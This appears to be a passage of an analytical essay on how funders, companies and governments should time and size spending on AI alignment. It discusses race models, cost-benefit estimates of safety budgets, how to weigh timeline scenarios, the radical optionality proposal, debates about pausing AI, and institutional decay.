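Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of the catastrophe to each side, and π the chance that the system is aligned. The average payoffs are then

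- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe would be equally bad for both sides, so it cancels out when a player compares the two. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 50%, deploying costs 10, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the prize is 50. The player who goes first loses 35 on average and the other loses 50, so each would rather go first, even though neither would lose anything if neither deployed. Without the race, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120, but the race makes it attractive at any prize above 20. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the top of the region would rise to 1,020 and the bottom would stay at 20.

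A player who thinks its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 40% chance of being aligned, it would rather go first, however small the prize. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, because the disaster would make both sides more afraid of catastrophe without changing what they gain by going first. The proposed remedies change the payoffs. Governments could make developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could agree to share the prize.

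The model's weak point is that each player compares going first only with going second, and never with both holding back. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players before a race begins, when they can still choose to cooperate, while Tan's describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether either side believes that the other would stop if it did. Rivalry also doesn't always lead to haste. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that companies competing to develop a technology may all delay if its prospects are uncertain enough. Tan's model can't show whether the pressure to hurry or the incentive to delay is stronger, because it doesn't account for the value of being able to wait.

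Unlike the companies in this race, an alignment funder keeps its money and still benefits from the results if another foundation pays for the same inspection programme first. The race affects funders mainly by leaving less time. Suppose it lowers the chance of finishing in time from 100% to 90% for a full start, from 80% to 60% with a core team, and from 40% to 20% after waiting. At a 30% chance of a switch, the core team is still the best choice, though its value falls from 32 to 14. The range in which it is best narrows from between 8.3% and 56% to between 12.5% and 47%. Below the new range, the funder should leave the problem alone, because waiting for the answer would leave too little time. Above it, the funder should start in full at once.

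## How much to spend, and how to divide it between early and late arrival

A funder can start every programme at the right time and still spend far too little or too much overall. Several economists have tried to calculate how much society should spend on making AI safe, and their estimates are enormous compared with current spending.

### What people spend now

Nobody publishes complete figures for alignment spending. Public grant lists and announcements suggest that foundations and wealthy donors gave a little over $500 million to AI safety in 2025, about $400 million of it from one funder, Coefficient Giving. They may give $1.5 to $2 billion in 2026. These totals are rough, count some money twice and include policy work as well as alignment research. But spending has clearly grown fast since 2020, for which *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate of about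 $50 million.

AI companies may spend more than the donors. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development in one week of July. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If about three quarters of that went to research, safety work used around $450 million that quarter, or $1.8 billion a year. This is a guess based on a single week. It leaves out salaries and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work.

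Companies also pay to run safeguards. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That money pays for watching models, and little of it is likely to produce better ways of aligning them. Independent researchers get far less. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, less than Anthropic spends on computing in two hours, to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest dedicated to independent alignment research.

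Even if the worldwide total were $10 billion a year, it would be about 0.03% of the GDP of the United States alone.

### What a cost-benefit model recommends

American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds a model on this comparison. The model counts only people already alive, so accepting it doesn't require caring about distant generations.

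In the model, society spends the same share of its income every year until a fixed date, when AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If society has spent G years' worth of GDP by then, the risk is

risk = δ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^G]

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by one whole year's GDP. Jones's main case has a risk of 1% ten years from now, with φ and ξ both at one half. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

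That result can't be right on its own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the benefit in years of income and the cost in ten-year periods, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. With both in the same units, society should spend nothing against a 1% risk and 15.8% against a 10% risk.

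The table gives the recommended share of GDP per year, first as Jones reports it and then with consistent units.

| Risk without spending | Danger in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as reported | 16.9% | 15.8% | 10.2% |
| 1%, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, corrected | 17% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 10%, corrected | 28% | 16% | 6% |

Jones says in the abstract of the published version that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. With corrected units and a ten-year wait, spending that much is justified only if the risk is above about 2.6%. Many AI researchers would put the risk that high, since the median answer in a large survey Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. There is therefore still a case for spending much more, but it now depends on a risk estimate that many economists would dispute.

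A longer wait lowers the recommended yearly spending, partly because there are more years in which to spend. Another reason is specific to the model, which treats everyone as a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. After a twenty-year wait, each person has only 20 years left to save, and after forty years there are none. In reality, other people will be 40 by then, including some who aren't born yet. If the average person at risk always has 40 years to live, the corrected figures for a 10% risk are 19% of GDP a year for a ten-year wait, 10% for twenty years and 5% for forty. Each comes to roughly two years' GDP in total, so on this version a longer wait spreads the spending out but hardly reduces it.

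The least certain number is the effectiveness of the spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the avoidable risk instead of half, the best response to a 5% risk ten years away would be to spend nothing. Nobody has evidence to show which of these two values is closer to the truth. The model also assumes that the first billion dollars is only slightly more effective than the hundredth, although the first billion would probably pay for much better projects. So a foundation can't use the model to judge whether its next grant is worthwhile, and a government could reasonably spend several times as much as now while rejecting a figure like 8% of GDP.

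### What people would pay once advanced AI exists

Growiec and Prettner ask how much of its consumption humanity would give up to remove the risk of extinction from AI. They compare a world in which AI is certainly aligned with one in which it may cause extinction, and assume AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Even to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, they would give up at least 10%.

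These figures are less startling than they sound. In an economy growing at 30% a year, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so people who gave up seven eighths of it would return to their consumption level of seven years earlier. They would be paying out of wealth that AI had already produced. Growiec and Prettner also assume that the payment buys complete safety, so their figure is the most anyone should pay for it, while Jones tries to estimate what to spend on research that may fail.

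Their analysis counts time from when AI takes over the world's main decisions, so it doesn't cover how much to spend in the decades before. As a rough guide to the effect of a wait, at the 3% discount rate in their main case, a benefit twenty years away would count for 55% as much as the same benefit now. That reduces the sum but leaves it far above present spending.

Growiec and Prettner's other main result is about whether to build such AI at all. They find that humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28% if people are as cautious about risk as most studies suggest. If people gain more from ever-rising wealth than those studies suggest, the acceptable risk rises to 45%. Because the result depends so heavily on one assumption about preferences, it is weak support for any particular budget.

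### How an AI company should divide its computing power

In two papers, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a single company during the last stage of AI development. This stage runs from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and would last 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months. The main scenario, which follows a worked example by the AI Futures Project, has a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control.

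*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a company that gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The 5% is close to Anthropic's 6%, although Anthropic's figure leaves out computing for customers. Moving part of the customers' share to safety, especially early in the period, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose about two months of service.

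*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a more drastic policy. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original speed. It can catch up because its computing power keeps growing. After a year's pause, work that once needed half of its computers needs only an eighth. One version of this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years.

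All these results depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements because nobody has measured it. In the scenario, a company using all its computing power takes 2.9 months to halve the danger. Bringing the most advanced system below the permitted monthly risk takes nearly six halvings, or about 17 months.

Neither paper covers a wait of decades, since both begin when the automated coder arrives and assume that the company then has no useful safety knowledge beyond what the starting risk reflects. But the second paper suggests a way to value earlier work. If researchers used the wait to find methods that halved the danger of the later systems, the company would need about 14 months instead of 17. That would save nearly three months of a leading company's entire computing power, at a time when every month of delay might let a rival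 catch up. However, many methods developed up to twenty years earlier might not work on the new systems.

### The case for spending little now

Money saved and invested at 5% a year above inflation is worth 2.7 times as much after twenty years. The people who spend it may also know which designs developers have chosen, and may be able to pay AI systems a few dollars an hour to do research. A richer society can also afford more safety. In most economic models of these risks, people put more of their resources into safety as they get richer, because another car or holiday improves their lives less, while staying alive to enjoy those lives matters more.

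Money for alignment could also buy vaccines or malaria nets now. These help people whether or not advanced AI arrives, and there is much stronger evidence for what such grants achieve. A foundation may also run out of good alignment projects, since experienced researchers and people who can judge proposals are both scarce. Doubling a budget in one year could mostly raise salaries.

Savings are useful only if they are spent before transformative AI arrives, which weakens the argument for saving. With a median wait of twelve years, the chance of arrival is about 5.6% a year, so savings have to earn about 6% a year to keep their expected value. With a median of four years, they have to earn 19%. Other people's spending raises the required return further, because later money will go to a more crowded field. If doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar, a field that grows by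 7% a year adds another seven percentage points to the required return.

Gan's first paper gives a reason to spend early even in a richer world. Safety knowledge protects against every danger that comes after it, so it is worth more when gained at the start of a dangerous period than near the end. The older growth models favour later spending partly because their dangers can continue for ever, while in Gan's model danger ends when development does. Starting early has less of this advantage during a long wait before any dangerous system exists.

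The case for saving is therefore strongest for things that money can buy quickly, such as computing time or the labour of AI researchers. It is weak for training people, which takes years. Where the reason to save is to wait for better information, starting small now often keeps the later choice open at little cost.

### Which arrival date offers the most leverage

After setting a total budget, a funder has to decide how to divide it among the possible arrival dates of transformative AI. This depends on the odds of each date and on leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then, which may differ between dates. If each doubling of effort for a given date brings roughly the same benefit, each date's share of the budget should be proportional to its odds multiplied by its leverage.

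*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note from January 2026 by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares the leverage offered by scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Full automation could come some time before AI transforms the world. MacAskill and Taylor argue that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future that follows would be, in reply to the common claim that the earliest date offers the most leverage because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will be greater.

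They split the value of that future into four conditions and estimated the chance of each, given that AI has not taken over and the earlier conditions hold. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible.

| Chance that | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
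| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, does lasting harm | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people avoid serious errors of judgement and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the four chances. Taylor's figure for 2045 should be 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 is still the best date for both authors.

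Taylor's reasoning about the concentration of power shows why the middle date does well. If automation comes in 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of an unbeatable lead, and a 22% chance that a small group would then seize control there. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and about a 50% chance of the same result if it gets one. Together these make the danger about 24%. By 2035, slower progress would leave more time to prevent an American coup, and she lowers that risk to 10%. By 2045, she raises China's chance of an unbeatable lead to 50%, which cancels the gain.

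Researchers should compare these values with how much risk their work could remove at each date. On Taylor's numbers, they should concentrate on 2027 rather than 2035 if their work would reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the earlier case. On MacAskill's numbers, the reduction would have to be at least 54% larger. For example, work that would cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

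MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably pass this test, and should concentrate on early arrival. They think funders should concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because there are too few trained people and organisations to use tens of billions of dollars well in a short period. Later arrival would also probably mean slower progress at the end, which would give funders more time to pay for research by AIs that people can still control. For work on improving a future without an AI takeover, such as preventing coups, they tentatively recommend concentrating on 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if advanced AI arrives then.

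Both acknowledge that their numbers support only weak conclusions. Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". They first expected later dates to look better, changed their minds after considering China's role, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily make 2027 look best. They consider the method more important than the results.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption about near-perfect futures. Someone who would be content with a world that avoided dictatorship and catastrophe needs only the first two rows. Using only those rows, the value for 2035 is 4 to 6% higher than for 2027, and 8 to 10% higher than for 2045. An official with these aims can treat the three futures as about equally valuable and consider only where the work would remove the most risk.

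### Where effort is most likely to change the outcome

One reason to favour work on early arrival is that people already know which companies to influence and what kind of AI to study, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Many people in AI safety also have close contacts at those companies now, and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead. Other considerations favour work on late arrival, since junior researchers and officials would be more senior by then, and a later American government might be more willing to regulate AI than the present one.

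Effort usually does the most good when success and failure are both quite likely. If each grant multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, it changes the probability of success about five times as much when the chance of disaster is 50% as when it is 5% or 95%. Someone who sees a 50% chance of disaster with early arrival and 5% with late arrival should therefore work on early arrival. Someone who sees a 95% chance with early arrival and 50% with late arrival should work on late arrival. So people who agree that early arrival is more dangerous can still disagree about whether to prepare for it.

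Leverage also depends on what others will do. Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to pay more attention to takeover risk over time, so few good projects may still lack funding by 2045. The rise in donations between 2020 and 2025 fits this expectation. A funder interested in late arrival should look for work that better-funded newcomers couldn't do just as well later.

### Whether preparation for late arrival can wait

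The most common argument for working only on early arrival is that preparation for late arrival can wait. If advanced AI comes soon, only work done now will help.

A simple example makes the case for working on early arrival first look strong. Suppose 100 researchers think that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2036 or 2046. If they divide their time equally over the decade until 2036, each scenario gets 500 person-years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, all of them can spend the next decade on late arrival, which then gets 1,500 person-years in total. To give both scenarios 1,000 person-years, they would have to spend the whole first decade on early arrival.

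But this counts every hour of work as equally useful whenever it happens. A programme of three five-year stages, each needing the results of the one before, would finish in 2051 if it began in 2036, however many people worked on it.

The example also holds the number of researchers at 100, though some of them could train others. Suppose 20 of the 100 spend the first decade recruiting and teaching, each brings in one new person every two years, and newcomers need six years of training. If AI arrives in 2036, the group will have done 880 person-years of research instead of 1,000, a loss of 12%. If AI arrives in 2046, it will have 1,820 person-years for the second decade instead of 1,000, a gain of 82%. These numbers are invented, but a field can produce a difference this large without extraordinary growth. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism movement, which supplies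 much of the field's money and staff, at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates its resources would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years, and 6 to 69 times as large after nineteen, though the upper figure is probably too high because no movement can grow at 25% a year for ever.

Forethought gives some examples of work that is hard to postpone:

- Students who hear about AI safety at school may need a decade or more to reach a position where they can help.
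- A politician who wins a state election now could hold national office by 2035 or 2045.
- Building a strong community of safety researchers in China would take a long time, and China is more likely to lead AI development if advanced AI comes late.

A more practical problem is that funders who postpone this work may never get to it. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, funders in 2036 will have the same reasons to put the near future first as they do today. A funder who follows the rule consistently would postpone the slow work every year until AI arrived. To avoid this, the funder has to set money aside for the slow work now or commit in advance to a date for starting it.

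### Whether work for early arrival is useful either way

A better argument for focusing on early arrival comes from one reply to Ord's essay, which accepted much of what he says about wide uncertainty but still recommended that most people concentrate on short timelines. Its author gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. He or she also claimed that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

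Much of this is plausible. After three years of testing today's models, someone will be a better researcher when later systems appear, and a law that requires companies to report dangerous failures could stay in force for decades. An outreach programme in schools, by contrast, would achieve almost nothing if advanced AI arrived in 2028. But the claim is weaker for research tied to current systems, because a late arrival gives developers more time to replace them. Work aimed at early arrival could also do harm if advanced AI arrives late, for example by using up political goodwill on an emergency that doesn't come.

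Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that all the money should go to early arrival. Take a research project worth 100 if AI comes early and 37 if it comes late, using the transfer estimated earlier for a tool that inspects transformers. A school programme at the same cost is worth nothing if AI comes early and L if it comes late. If p is the chance of late arrival, the school programme is better when

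L > 100 × (1 − p)/p + 37

The school programme has to be worth more than 187 if the chance of late arrival is 40%, and more than 937 if it is 10%. Several programmes might exceed the first figure, but few could exceed the second.

Training researchers is worthwhile at a lower chance of late arrival because some of them finish training before an early arrival. In the example with 20 recruiters, 100 person-years of recruiting produce 40 person-years of research by 2036 and about 410 in the following decade. Recruiting is then a better use of time than direct research that keeps 37% of its value if the chance of late arrival is above about 13%. If each recruiter brings in only one person every five years, that threshold rises to about 39%. If "early" meant 2030 instead of 2036, none of the recruits would have finished training by then, so the thresholds would rise to about 20% and 43%.

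## Choosing the preparations to begin now

Some projects to prepare for the late arrival of advanced AI have to start much sooner than others, so it helps to sort them into four groups. Low-regret work is worth funding whether transformative AI comes early or late. Small starts are modest projects that make a later expansion quicker. Some steps don't improve safety by themselves but preserve an option that would otherwise disappear. The remaining work can wait because funders can buy it quickly when it is needed.

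The table sorts nine measures this way. Its entries are rough judgements, and a funder who knows more about a particular project should change them.

| Measure | Lead time | Transfer | Upkeep | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | 2–3 years with a technical background, about 6 for a doctorate | High | Salaries every year | Low-regret |
| Evaluation methods | Months to write a test, years for regulators to trust it | High for the team, low for any one test | High, because tests wear out | Low-regret |
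| Interpretability | 6–18 months to help with today's models, many years for a tool that regulators rely on | Low to medium | High, because new designs need new tools | Small start |
| Foundational theory | A decade or more | High in principle, little used so far | Low | Small start |
| Research capacity in China | Probably ten years or more | High | Moderate, and at the mercy of politics | Small start |
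| Government technical staff | Several years | High | High | Keeps a choice open |
| Reporting and whistleblower rules | 1–3 years | High if an agency can update the definitions | Little money, but constant political defence | Keeps a choice open |
| Reserves of money | None, but years to turn money into skilled people | Complete | Must earn about 6–19% a year to keep their expected value | Keeps a choice open |
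| Routine experiments on today's models | Days or weeks with AI agents | Low | None | Can wait |

### Why the measures fall where they do

Trained researchers and good tests help with today's systems, and the researchers can later work on new ones. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI among the investments that are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a new paradigm. Writing about national support for AI research in general, they also warn that stopping and restarting programmes whenever forecasts change is costly. A funder would probably do better to pay for ten new researchers every year than for fifty after a year of alarming headlines and none for the next four.

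Tests of AI models need more upkeep than they seem to. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was new in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to human experts, and soon the leading models' scores were too similar for the exam to be much use in comparing them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become outdated in this way within two years. Tests written now would therefore be outdated by 2045, so preparing for then requires a team that can keep writing new ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady funding for such teams instead of one-off grants.

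Interpretability and foundational theory are both worth starting now on a small scale, for different reasons. Interpretability tools may stop working if the AI paradigm changes, but a small group can maintain the skills and try them on each new design. Detailed maps of a single model can wait. Theory requires paying only a few people, and later AI researchers may be able to continue it, but it has had little influence so far, which makes a large programme hard to justify.

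The case for building research capacity in China rests mostly on Forethought's argument that China is more likely to lead if advanced AI comes late. There is little evidence about which grants would work. Still, any agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs would need people in both countries who could check compliance, and a few fellowships and joint workshops would be an inexpensive start.

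Routine experiments can wait because AI agents already do some of them far more cheaply than people can. This applies only to preparing for advanced AI that arrives late. A company about to release a system can't put off finding out whether it is safe.

Preparations that need upkeep cost more the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the average wait is about 1.44 times the median, or about 17 years for a median of twelve and six years for a median of four. A team that costs $5 million a year would cost an average of about $87 million over the longer wait and $29 million over the shorter one. A small start therefore has to be cheap to maintain as well as to begin, and it is much easier to justify if the team does useful work in the meantime.

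### Radical optionality

Governments face a similar choice, except that they can also make laws. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April, propose that governments avoid strict rules on AI for now but rapidly build the ability to regulate it well. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They make four assumptions:

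1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm will come of it, or how society should respond.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Only the first depends on an early date. Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July with a period of about 15 years, and it still works for 20 or 30 years if governments can afford to maintain what they build. But Winter and Bullock accept that most of their policies would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI was clearly not coming.

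The policies are mostly modest:

- Companies would report safety tests and security measures to a government agency, and publish whatever they could without revealing trade secrets. Independent auditors would later check that they followed their own safety plans. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.
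- The law would protect employees who warned the government of serious dangers, even if nobody had broken a law. California's present law on catastrophic AI risks protects only staff who are responsible for managing those risks.
- Governments would test leading models themselves and support independent testers such as METR. They would also help companies protect their models from foreign spies.
- Agencies would hire more experts than their present work requires. They might also keep a "reserve corps" of specialists from private companies to call on in an emergency.
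- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal rule to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state regulation from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock point out that such a ban would have been hard to reverse, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

The plan is "radical" because its proponents think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a policy has a 95% chance of wasting its money, a 5% chance of improving how transformative AI arrives would justify the cost a thousand times over.

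For the budgets they have in mind, this is nearly right. At the official American value of $10 million a life, a $100 million programme with a 5% chance of working is worthwhile if success would save 200 lives on average. Success would only have to lower the risk that everyone in the United States dies by less than one in a million. A $100 billion programme with the same chance of working would have to lower that risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is a much stronger claim for a hiring scheme. The argument also doesn't help an official choose between two programmes, because nearly every programme meets its standard. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about people who defend every safety expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Political capital is scarce even when money isn't, so a minister who uses it on whistleblowers may have less for a treaty.

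### Objections from both sides

Some critics want strict rules immediately, such as licensing that requires developers to prove a system safe before building it. Winter and Bullock reply that governments predict technology badly. A 1992 American law on home taping was mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it, because people began copying music on personal computers. They also expect research to continue in authoritarian countries, and see no realistic chance of banning advanced AI soon. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that the European approach risks creating rules without the expertise to enforce them.

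The essay's own examples support these critics, though. It says institutions often fail to notice exponential growth until too late, and cites the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off. A government that made the same mistake about AI could fail to act in time even with excellent staff and full legal powers. Radical optionality therefore depends on someone deciding when to use the powers, which is as hard as building them.

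Libertarian critics fear that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously enough to leave out wider emergency powers, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also answer those who would leave oversight to private bodies by pointing out that even the best-known proposals for private regulators need a competent government office to license those regulators.

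Events in 2026 suggest that governments can act bluntly without any of this preparation. In June the US Commerce Department used an obscure export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the ban before the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans, according to a Ukrainian report by Syzov (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. Better technical staff might have made the ban unnecessary or better targeted, though a libertarian could answer that they might equally have made it last longer.

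### Slowing AI down to keep choices open

A society that delays advanced AI can still build it later, but it may not be able to undo a disaster. Delay is therefore another way to preserve option value. It also has a large downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might cure much of what kills them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He counts only people already alive, who have 40 years left on average, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. On these assumptions, if the only choice were now or never, launching it now would lengthen their lives on average unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%.

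People can also wait while researchers make it safer. With lives that long at stake, Bostrom's condition for waiting another year is roughly

p × s > (1 − p) × d

where p is the present chance of catastrophe, s is the share of that risk that a year of safety work removes, and d is the chance of dying in a year from other causes, here 1 in 40. If p is 20% and s is 10%, both sides equal 2%, so waiting has almost stopped being worthwhile. The table shows how long Bostrom's full model recommends waiting.

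| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying advanced AI for a long time is worthwhile when the danger is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If safety work progresses very fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves little.

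Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system is built, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would usually last months or a few years. In one of his scenarios, advanced AI is twenty years away and the starting risk is 50%. If people could skip the wait, they would choose to skip all twenty years and then pause for 1.3 years.

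On this view a wait of decades is mostly a loss, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. In his now-or-never comparison, Bostrom also considers a case where successful AI adds only 20 years to the average life. With that gain, and a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would be almost eleven years instead of eight months. Better medicine would also favour delay by lowering the death rate in the meantime, and Bostrom thinks such medical progress is more plausible if advanced AI is decades away. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them fully would probably accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. He also says that the models don't settle any particular policy.

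### The case for stopping now

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Even in Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 99%, it is best to wait about 16 years when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and 35 years when it removes 1%. If safety work achieves nothing, it is best never to build superintelligence. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how dangerous the systems are and whether researchers are making them safer, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be unlikely to accept a timetable that leaves a large risk at the end.

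People also disagree about what those inside AI companies should do. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option for more careful companies to race ahead, spend their lead on safety, and release a system just before less careful rivals overtake them. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who think they are the good side build the dangerous system first. Alexander rejects the alternative, in which worried employees leave at once and tell governments and the press why. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has written an open letter asking such employees to consider leaving (Scott 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*).

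Bostrom's own figures make the plan to race ahead look fragile. He says it is unclear who is in front and puts any lead at a few months, while several of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. A company couldn't pause that long unless its rivals did too.

Most funders can't stop or slow AI themselves, but they can help make a pause possible. For example, they could pay for ways to verify that a large data centre is idle, which inspectors would need if the United States and China agreed to suspend training. This would keep that choice open, and it would be useful whether governments wanted a brief pause or a long ban. Verification wouldn't stop governments from misusing a pause. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, such as an exemption for military projects or research moving to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that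 AI advanced suddenly when it ended.

### When standing capacity decays

Teams lose people while they wait. A group that loses 15% of its members a year and doesn't replace them has about a fifth of its original members left after ten years. The best people may leave first, because AI companies can pay them many times a government salary.

The American government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its leaders much faster than that. Collin Burns left the top job in April 2026 after less than a week. Sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). That month the White House launched a new AI security programme,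 and Syzov notes that the centre was not among the agencies named in it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre still had no permanent head, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House.

The country therefore still has a testing centre, but planners could easily overestimate what it would do in an emergency. Independence may also be hard to restore. A reader of Bullock's July article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff there.

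Britain's equivalent has lasted better so far. Winter and Bullock report that it has about ten times the funding of the American centre, and that Conservative and Labour governments have both made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of its performance targets. Its funding and its support from both parties probably helped, though one institute's record over a few years is weak evidence of what would last for decades. The institute also has regular work, testing models before their release, whereas a standing team waiting for an emergency would be harder to staff and easier to cut.

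Legal powers can disappear before anyone uses them. The Biden administration's reporting rule depended on an executive order, and officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order. Companies' comments on the rule had mostly been about details and security, and none had objected to the basic idea. A law would have been harder to remove, but getting Congress to pass one would also have been much harder. Supporters of a new power should probably try to give it some routine use, such as a yearly report that other officials rely on, so that someone has a reason to want it kept.

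### Rules that fix the wrong definition

Early laws can also stay in force after they are outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. Winter and Bullock conclude that the law would have been more or less obsolete within months.

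That is a little harsh, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the law would still have covered other companies' most expensive models. But the law would have missed an important model, and changing its cost threshold would have required another bill. Earlier drafts had a definition that officials could update more easily. Legislators probably added the fixed threshold to reassure start-ups, so a more flexible bill might have had less support.

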